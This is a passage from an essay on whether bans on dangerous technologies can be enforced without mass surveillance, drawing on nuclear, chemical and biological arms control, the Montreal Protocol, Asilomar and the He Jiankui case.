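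In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) gave a similar example, in which software searches a trillion events, such as phone calls, emails and purchases, for ten real terrorist plots. It would produce a billion false alarms for every plot it found, and the police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots every day. Even with an accuracy of 99.9999%, which Schneier called absurd, the software would produce 2,750 false alarms a day, and reducing false alarms that far would cause it to miss some of the real plots.

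An expert committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), finding that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Companies had used automated analysis successfully against consumer fraud, where they had well-organised data and constant practice, but terrorists are rare and try to hide what they are doing. Software has since become far better at analysing text and images. But in the example with six billion people, the error rate would have to fall to about one in six million before there was only one false alarm for each violator.

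A second check, independent of the first and equally accurate, would clear all but about 6,000 of the innocent suspects, leaving about 7,000 people for investigators to look at closely. But it would also miss about ten more violators, and someone would have to carry it out on six million people. If that means searching their homes, the system is already very intrusive.

Watching fewer people helps even more. The same 0.1% error rate, applied to the 180,000 regular authors whom Sotos counted, would flag only 180 innocent people. Watching only this group would be enough if making a plague required professional training, because the violators would mostly be in it. If an amateur could do it by following instructions, the authorities would be watching the wrong people. The claim that a government must watch everyone therefore depends both on a small footprint and on violators being indistinguishable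 from everyone else, including in what they know and buy.

### Three ways of watching

Inspecting sites is very different from mass surveillance of a population, and targeted monitoring falls between them. It means continuously observing a limited class of actors, materials or machines, such as enrichment plants or large data centres. Critics often write as if any enforcement would lead to the bathroom surveillance Postrel describes.

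| | Inspection | Targeted monitoring | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the authorities watch | Declared or suspected sites | A limited class of actors, materials or machines | A whole population, without individual suspicion |
| What they collect | Samples, records and observations from a visit | A continuous record of one kind of activity | Routine records of people's lives, such as messages, movements or purchases |
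| Who usually holds it | The inspectors and the owner of the site | A regulator, or a company that must report to one | Police, intelligence agencies, or companies whose records they can search |
| What they may do with it | Check a declaration and report a breach | Look into an irregularity in that activity | Investigate anyone for anything, unless the law sets limits |

Under any of these systems, a government can choose well or badly who holds the records and what they may do with them. An inspector sent to check a laboratory for a forbidden virus could also pass the names of its staff to the secret police, which would be much worse than the check itself. A country could collect everyone's purchase records but let investigators open a file only with a judge's permission. This would still be mass surveillance, but it would be much less dangerous than a system that any police officer could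 search.

The National Research Council thought that American law mainly restricted how agencies obtained records and did little to restrict how they used them. The council wanted limits on use, independent oversight and redress for people whom a programme had wrongly harmed. Such rules are meant to prevent function creep, the spread of a monitoring power to purposes or people it was not set up for.

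### Whether surveillance alone is totalitarian

The word "totalitarian" came from Fascist Italy, whose leaders used it approvingly for a state that left nothing outside itself. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* describes the two classic scholarly accounts. In one, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian rule sought the "permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life", relied on an ideology that aimed to transform human nature, and continued its terror after the police had destroyed all real opposition. She thought only Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the regimes it set up in Eastern Europe had gone this far.

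In 1956 the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of a totalitarian dictatorship: an official ideology, a single party that usually had one leader, a police force that used terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed economy. Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that the two men did not clearly specify what counts as meeting each condition. The list is therefore more useful for recognising Stalin's Soviet Union than for judging borderline cases.

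Surveillance alone does not meet either definition. A government could record every conversation and still allow rival parties, private businesses and a hostile press. Such a country would be frightening to live in, and it would have lost much of the private sphere that totalitarian states try to abolish, but its government would not be trying to control all of social life. Postrel's charge of totalitarianism therefore depends on her other claim, that Joy wanted the whole species to follow one plan.

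The economist Bryan Caplan gives another reason to separate the two. In *The totalitarian threat*, he argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. On this view, the extreme methods came from that aim. A government that wants people to stop making viruses has a much narrower aim, and it can leave their religion, work and family life alone.

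Joy's version of relinquishment fits this defence less well, because he wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Enforcing that limit strictly would require censorship, a step towards the monopoly of communications on Friedrich and Brzezinski's list. A ban on a type of machine would not require censorship.

Critics can use a distinction from Arendt's *Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). The police of an ordinary despot look for suspects, people whose thoughts or past give some reason for suspicion. Totalitarian police pursue an "objective enemy", whom the government has defined in advance and who need not have done or intended anything. The six million innocent people in the earlier example are uncomfortably close to being objective enemies, since the system would have picked them out for resembling a violator. If investigators check the evidence and clear them, they are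 only suspects, though on very thin grounds. But if the government takes away their jobs or imprisons them because the system flagged them, it has begun to treat a category of people as enemies.

The claim that mass surveillance *leads to* totalitarian rule is more plausible than the claim that it already is totalitarian. It doesn't require the system's creators to have bad intentions, since a later government could inherit it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to prevent the misuse of powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarian actors could capture the institutions responsible. It doesn't consider a permanent totalitarian regime particularly likely, partly because citizens and other countries would resist. Arendt observed that totalitarian governments moved the centre of power from the army to the police. A state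 that relied on its police to prevent human extinction would have a strong reason to do the same, and would find it difficult to refuse them anything.

### Four hard cases

The easiest case is the inspection of a uranium enrichment plant, which produces material for reactors and potentially for bombs. An inspector measures the uranium, compares the results with the plant's records and leaves. If he installs cameras that keep running after he has gone, inspection has become targeted monitoring. The staff lose some privacy at work, but not outside it. This is far from totalitarian, even though treaty inspections can be very thorough.

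A law that makes banks report large cash deposits is harder to classify. It resembles mass surveillance in that it covers every customer and requires no suspicion, but the government receives a report only when somebody deposits more than a set amount, which most people never do. As long as that threshold stays high, the law is targeted monitoring of one kind of transaction. By changing that one number to zero, the government could get a record of every cash deposit in the country. A rule that made suppliers report orders for a dangerous material could be expanded just as easily. Like the bank law, though, it would let the authorities check a chokepoint, a scarce input or supplier that the activity depends on, and leave everyone else alone.

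Warrantless checks of home laboratories might affect fewer people than the bank rule, but they intrude much further. Visits to registered laboratories whose owners agreed to them as a condition of a licence are inspection. But a person planning a plague will not apply for a licence, so inspectors would have to enter homes with no declared laboratory to find him. Suppose a forbidden project takes six months, and inspectors arrive at random times and always recognise the work. To catch 99% of such projects, they would have to visit every home about nine times a year.

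This would be mass surveillance, close to what Postrel described. A government that did it would not automatically be totalitarian, since it could still hold elections and obey its courts, but it is hard to imagine voters accepting the surveillance for long or courts allowing it. Critics can fairly conclude that if the work really is so easy to hide at home, a free country could not realistically stop it with physical searches.

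Many people who hear this objection probably imagine the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By 1988, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files until 2021. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so about one person in 57 was a Stasi employee or informer. At the same ratio, a world of six billion people would need about 105 million staff and informers, although computers could now do much of the listening.

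The Stasi, which called itself the "Shield and Sword of the Party", opened letters, eavesdropped on critics of the regime and secretly broke into their homes. It also intimidated dissidents and disrupted opposition groups. Friedrich and Brzezinski counted the communist states of Eastern Europe as totalitarian, and the party's control of politics and the economy was as important to this classification as surveillance was.

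A service as large as the Stasi that looked only for forbidden viruses and answered to independent courts would be a different institution. But it would still have the staff, informers and files, so a government that wanted a Stasi would have little left to build. The Stasi is therefore better evidence that mass surveillance could lead to totalitarianism than that all mass surveillance is already totalitarian.

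### Whether the cure is worse

East Germans stormed the Stasi's headquarters in January 1990, so even a state that watched its people so closely could fall. Caplan worried that a totalitarian world government might last much longer. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance, which he admitted was guesswork, that one will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also argued that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could help bring about this greater threat.

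The decision whether to accept a ban depends less on the total chance of tyranny than on how much the ban would add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban reduces the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of lasting world tyranny from 5% to 8%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should accept the ban, because it removes five percentage points of risk and adds three, but someone who thinks tyranny twice as bad as extinction should refuse it. Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers, so an argument that depends on them is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from a different view.

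Critics can avoid the comparison if another strategy is about as safe and restricts liberty less. Postrel proposed one in Reason. She wanted as many ways as possible to recover from disaster, "a portfolio of resilient responses", because nobody can foresee or eliminate every hazard. She pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons but had kept its Centers for Disease Control and continued to vaccinate its soldiers. Writing for the Extropy Institute, More wanted open societies to speed up their research so that they would be the first to have defences against nanotechnology and engineered diseases.

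Like a ban, these defences could fail by missing a small fraction of threats. Joy quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a local missile defence might let through only a few percent of the missiles but that a shield for a whole country was nonsense. If one plague is enough to end civilisation, a defence that stops 99 plagues out of 100 is no safer than a ban that catches 99 violators out of 100. Critics who reject a ban because some violators would evade it cannot simply assume that a defence would stop every attack.

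Defences have an advantage because they can partly work. A vaccine that protects most people may save civilisation even if it comes too late for many of them, whereas catching a violator after he has released a plague achieves very little. Joy objected that developing defences would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He feared, for example, that Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. This objection is much less convincing for vaccines.

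A country can also combine a ban with a defence. If the ban stops 99 out of 100 violators, and the defence stops 99 out of 100 of the attacks that get past the ban, the chance that none of 1,000 violators succeeds is about 90%. Neither measure would have to be perfect, and the ban wouldn't require total surveillance if cheaper methods caught enough people.

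## How bans on weapons and industrial chemicals have been policed

Governments have policed bans on dangerous materials for decades, and that experience helps test the premise that they can find small violations only by watching everyone. Five international regimes cover nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear test explosions and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Their records vary a great deal, but none relies on mass surveillance.

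| Regime | Object of monitoring | Who does the monitoring | Effect on people outside the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Almost none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons stocks, and factories handling certain chemicals above set amounts | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and national authorities | Almost none, apart from criminal laws against chemical weapons |
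| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, beyond what governments report about themselves | Nobody | None |
| Nuclear test ban | Tremors, sounds and radioactive traces | A commission in Vienna with stations around the world | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade in ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments and customs officers, with atmospheric scientists as an outside check | Customs checks, and rules for people who repair refrigerators and air conditioners |

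### Counting uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, can therefore focus its monitoring on these materials. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes its safeguards, now in force in 192 states, as technical measures to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons.

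Most of the work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much material arrives, leaves and stays, the government reports the totals, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check those records. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. That is an average of about seven cameras for each of the 191 states involved.

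IAEA inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity" rather than trying to account for every gram. The agency defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The timing of checks depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components, which the IAEA estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors.

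A state can cheat by falsifying its records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. It can also take a little at a time. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so bookkeeping alone cannot rule this out at the largest plants. Inspectors have dealt with the problem by watching those plants more closely, and it has never given them a reason to watch the public.

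### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Postrel cited Iraq as evidence that a government can hide weapons from inspectors on territory it controls. She was right about the years before 1991. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalled that the IAEA had visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The rest was clearly in use, and the press had speculated for years about its purpose, but the inspectors had no hard information.

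After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found buildings stripped of equipment, with debris from elsewhere scattered around to hide what had gone on there. At Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a factory for electrical transformers, the inspectors noticed a huge power supply that did not fit this use. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large buried discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

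The second team went looking for the equipment. When guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. Within days Iraq had admitted to three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, or about 40 significant quantities at the IAEA's figure of ten tonnes each.

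This programme was enormous, with its own factories, imported uranium and a large payroll. The inspectors had missed it because they had no right to go and look. Saddam Hussein's secret police watched Iraqis very closely at the time, but this did not expose the programme because the police worked for the government that was breaking the ban.

The critics could fairly point out that the discovery followed a lost war and depended on spying. Thorne credits intelligence sources with leading the inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad that held documents on the weapons project. Some intelligence comes from photographs of buildings, but some comes from informers and intercepted messages, and the IAEA has little control over how member states obtained what they pass on. An inspection regime can therefore look less intrusive than it is if it relies on surveillance done by others.

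A speaker in a conversation about this history, published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, recalled that after Iraq no plan for stronger safeguards made sense unless it could give assurance that there was no undeclared work. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplement that states may choose to accept. Those that accept it must report on related research and manufacturing, even where no nuclear material is present, and let inspectors into more places, usually at a day's notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that look for microscopic particles of uranium.

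Even with these powers, the inspectors are slow to conclude that a country is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 states had the protocol in force alongside full safeguards. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

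A state that stays outside the system can get further with a secret weapons programme. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993. It did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so before then the IAEA had no right to inspect its whole programme.

### Inspectors shut out of Iran and North Korea

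The IAEA's wider powers worked in Iran for as long as Iran allowed them. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors entered Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places Iran had not declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each. Israel's prime minister had publicly named Turquzabad in 2018 as the site of a secret nuclear warehouse, so here too the agency had help from spies. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its declared plants.

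That ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to restart inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and between the February attacks and early June inspectors reached only those at the Bushehr power station.

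The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The stock includes an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which is consistent with the roughly ten weapons reported by Shafaq News. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this uranium before the bombing, so the accounting had worked well until they lost access.

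By November 2026 little had changed. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Bushehr was again the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, and that four Western powers had accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors also still don't know exactly where Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

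North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. The IAEA follows its nuclear programme through satellite images and open sources such as photographs in the state media. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) described a new building with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. Two months later, AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that the outside of a further extension, begun in mid-September, was finished by late October. The IAEA could see the building go up within weeks, but it cannot measure the uranium inside or stop the work.

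These are serious failures, and any plan to police a ban by inspection has to expect that some states will shut the inspectors out. Mass surveillance would not have helped, because the Iranian and North Korean governments would have run it. The governments that wanted to enforce the ban used sanctions and, in Iran, bombs. The critics of 2000 had mostly described a choice between a ban that fails and a police state, overlooking the possibility that countries would enforce a ban by war.

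### Chemical factories and chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. They must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. They must also declare factories that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects about 240 of these in a normal year. The inspectors compare each factory with its declaration and look for signs of chemicals that should not be there.

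The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most successful disarmament treaty, measured by weapons destroyed. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stock, and the OPCW announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that member states had declared. Chemical weapons are bulky and destroying them takes large plants, so inspectors could observe the work without learning anything about the people who lived nearby.

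The treaty is much less suited to finding small quantities. A laboratory doesn't have to declare the most dangerous agents if it makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine. Around ten milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill. The negotiators accepted this gap because they were worried about armies, which need tonnes, and because closing it would have required inspecting many university and hospital laboratories.

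A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote. Challenge inspections are the treaty's strongest power, but no government has ever requested one. Governments may fear that others will retaliate with demands of their own, or that an inspection that finds nothing will clear a guilty state.

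Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but the declaration was incomplete. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and chlorine on Douma a year later. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

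OPCW staff doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons almost from the start, and spent years asking about gaps in it and about traces in their samples that Syria could not explain. Enforcement failed mostly because Russia protected Assad in the Security Council. Chlorine posed a different problem because towns use it to purify drinking water. For that reason it is not on the treaty's lists, and inspectors could not have treated a tank of it as evidence of a violation.

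### Warrants and a poisoned doorknob

The 1998 American act that implements the treaty is some evidence that inspection need not erode ordinary legal protections. Officials must first ask the owner of a site for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant from a judge for a routine inspection of a declared factory. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause and describing the place to be searched. Joy's essay left out these protections for individuals.

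They made the treaty less effective. The act also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, an exception that is not in the treaty and that other governments could copy. Protecting some of Americans' privacy therefore weakened verification, as Joy had said it would.

The act also made it a crime for anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon, and defined the term so broadly that it could include almost any toxic chemical put to harmful use. *Bond v. United States* (2014) tested the limits of this definition. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors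 charged Bond under the act, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local assault, and that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct, but that Congress had no power to pass it.

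Both sides can use this case. Congress passed the law to carry out an arms treaty, and prosecutors used it in a quarrel between neighbours, with no emergency to excuse this. The courts did not undo it until 2014. But the prosecutors extended the reach of the criminal law without any new surveillance. The friend complained to the local police, who did little, and then to the postal service, whose inspectors put cameras around her home and filmed Bond at the mailbox. The inspectors were acting on a victim's complaint and had a particular place to watch.

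### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy took as his model, came into force in 1975 with no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then expanded its programme in secret. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many of them at a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this believable. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

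The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest violation of any arms treaty, and the treaty it broke, the Biological Weapons Convention, is the one closest to Joy's technologies. Critics of relinquishment can reasonably cite it as evidence that biology is too easy to hide. However, the programme had production plants and test sites and caused deaths, and outsiders went without proof for so long partly because they had no right to visit. When British and American experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, they saw equipment such as chambers for testing airborne germs and left convinced that the work was offensive.

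UN inspectors in Iraq, who had much stronger powers, had a similar experience a few years later when they discovered that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had found the programme by comparing suppliers' records with plausible demand, which required no information about private citizens.

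From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added a way to verify compliance with the treaty. It would have required declarations about certain laboratories, allowed visits to them and provided for investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make it easier to catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

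The United States rejected the protocol in 2001 but remains a member of the convention. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wrongly writes that it withdrew from the convention. Hughes, who shared Joy's fears but favoured regulation over bans, is more reliable on the motives. He attributes the rejection to concern for the secrets of biotechnology companies and of American research on biological defence, and adds that developing countries held up the talks by insisting on help with peaceful biotechnology. Joy had foreseen the commercial objection when he proposed stronger protection for intellectual property. Joy's libertarian critics worried most about the privacy of ordinary citizens, but this played little part in the protocol's defeat.

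Mahley's first argument is harder to answer. Weapons work and vaccine work can use the same equipment, and a small laboratory can clean up before a visit. Visits might have exposed another program the size of Biopreparat, but there is no good evidence that they would have exposed a dozen people making weapons with rented equipment.

### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring works very well. It opened for signature in 1996, but several states that must ratify it before it takes effect, including the United States and China, have never done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the monitoring network anyway, and about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. Seismometers detect tremors, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors pick up sound waves in the sea and the air, and other stations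 filter the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. It detected the first even though the yield was less than a kiloton and much of the network was still unbuilt. About two weeks after that test, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. The sensors provide no information about individuals. The network's use has still expanded beyond its original purpose, as governments now also use the data for things like tsunami warnings, but there seems to be little objection to this.

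The network can miss a very small explosion, especially if a state sets it off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only once it is in force. It also covers only test explosions, and a state can design, build and store a bomb without causing any tremor.

### Measuring the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to relinquishment than the nuclear, chemical and biological arms treaties, which ban weapons but leave the underlying technology legal. It made industry stop producing whole families of useful chemicals for nearly all purposes. Every country belongs to it, and members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside it. Governments license the trade and report how much they produce, import and export, but there are no international inspectors.

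Smuggling was common in the 1990s, when old car air conditioners still needed the banned gases, and American customs officers made many seizures. A later violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Reported production had fallen to almost nothing by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The best explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, and that somebody was making the gas again.

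Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to work out where the polluted air had come from. In 2019 they reported that annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had visited and telephoned Chinese foam companies, several of which freely admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government began a campaign of factory inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

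This is good evidence that small violations can be found without universal surveillance. Many of the foam makers were small workshops that would have been very hard to find in a country of 1.4 billion people. Scientists first measured the whole atmosphere, then narrowed the source to two provinces, and nobody needed to visit a factory until after that.

The method has limits that matter for Joy's case. It detected the violators because together they released thousands of tonnes; a single workshop would not have been detected. Nobody has traced the rest of the rise, partly because there are too few monitoring stations near other possible sources. About five years passed between the start of the new emissions and the first report. The ozone layer can recover from five years of violations, but an engineered plague would do its damage in much less time.

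### States and individuals

The regimes that caught violators without much intrusion policed activities that were large or left a physical trace. Uranium enrichment needs power and special equipment, and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and CFC-11 stays in the air for decades. Activities of this sort can be policed without universal surveillance. When these regimes failed, it was usually because inspectors could not get in or because governments would not act on what they knew.

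A defender of the premise can reply that these regimes bind states, whereas Joy was worried about individuals. A murderer may need only a flask, rather than the factories a state would need to build a chemical arsenal. Any threshold that exempts ordinary laboratories from inspection also exempts a murderer who works below it. On this view, the regimes were unintrusive because they never attempted the harder task of stopping individuals.

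The reply is mostly right, though it overlooks the laws that states must pass for their own citizens. The chemical treaty requires each member to forbid private people from doing what the treaty forbids governments to do. Since 2004 the Security Council has also required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Hughes thought that most countries had not properly updated their laws to match such agreements, so these duties may be weaker in practice than their wording suggests. But they show that a government can apply a ban to individuals through licences, suppliers and ordinary criminal investigation.

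The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of how much a private group can hide. In March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. It had built a chemical plant to make the sarin and bought the ingredients through front companies. Neighbours had complained of strange fumes in the summer of 1994, and that autumn police had found sarin residues in soil near the cult's compound. If police had acted more decisively on this evidence, they might have prevented the attack without watching anyone outside the cult.

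Aum's biological work is much more troubling. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building for several days. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities did not realise it was anthrax until years later. Nobody died, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain.

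## How limits on research, knowledge and home production have been policed

Aum Shinrikyo still needed a compound, a staff and front companies. People can break other bans with much less, by publishing an idea, running an experiment in an ordinary laboratory or making something in a kitchen. Some limits on such activities have required almost no surveillance, while drug prohibition has required a great deal.

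### Biologists who needed grants

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

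The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Universities set up committees to review experiments, and a university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although most promised to. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He had to resign as head of his division and lost some of his grants.

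This kind of control needs very little surveillance, because scientists do most of the reporting themselves. They describe an experiment to get a grant and explain their methods to get it published. A funder or a journal can reject the work, a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and colleagues can stop working with someone they no longer trust.

But it binds only people who need these things. The Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat at about the time of Asilomar, and the scientists in its secret weapons programme did not need American grants. Asilomar is also weak evidence that scientists will give up a field for good, because the pause lasted only months and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen.

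### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries later banned human reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal law against it. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling for a ban on all human cloning, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining, according to UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008).

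Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced one in December 2002 but never let outsiders test the child. Companies now sell cloned dogs and horses, so people with the relevant skills can be hired. But few people want a cloned child, and the risks are severe. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A fertility clinic that tried human cloning would risk its licence for very few customers, so governments have had little need to look for offenders.

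Editing the genes of an embryo has more appeal, since it might spare a family an inherited disease. In 2015 a UNESCO bioethics committee said that doctors should alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV.

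He Jiankui had got around most of the gatekeepers. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised his own money and forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists knew what he was doing and did not raise the alarm publicly, which counts against Joy's hope that whistleblowers would help enforce a ban. The experiment became public when a journalist found He's entry in a clinical trial register. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

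He Jiankui was easy to catch because he wanted to be famous and had already prepared a publicity campaign. His punishment may well have deterred other doctors, but it came after the edited babies were born. Catching violators afterwards is tolerable for a ban on editing embryos, where one violation affects a few children and their descendants, but not for a ban on making plagues, where one violation could start an epidemic.

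### Mirror bacteria

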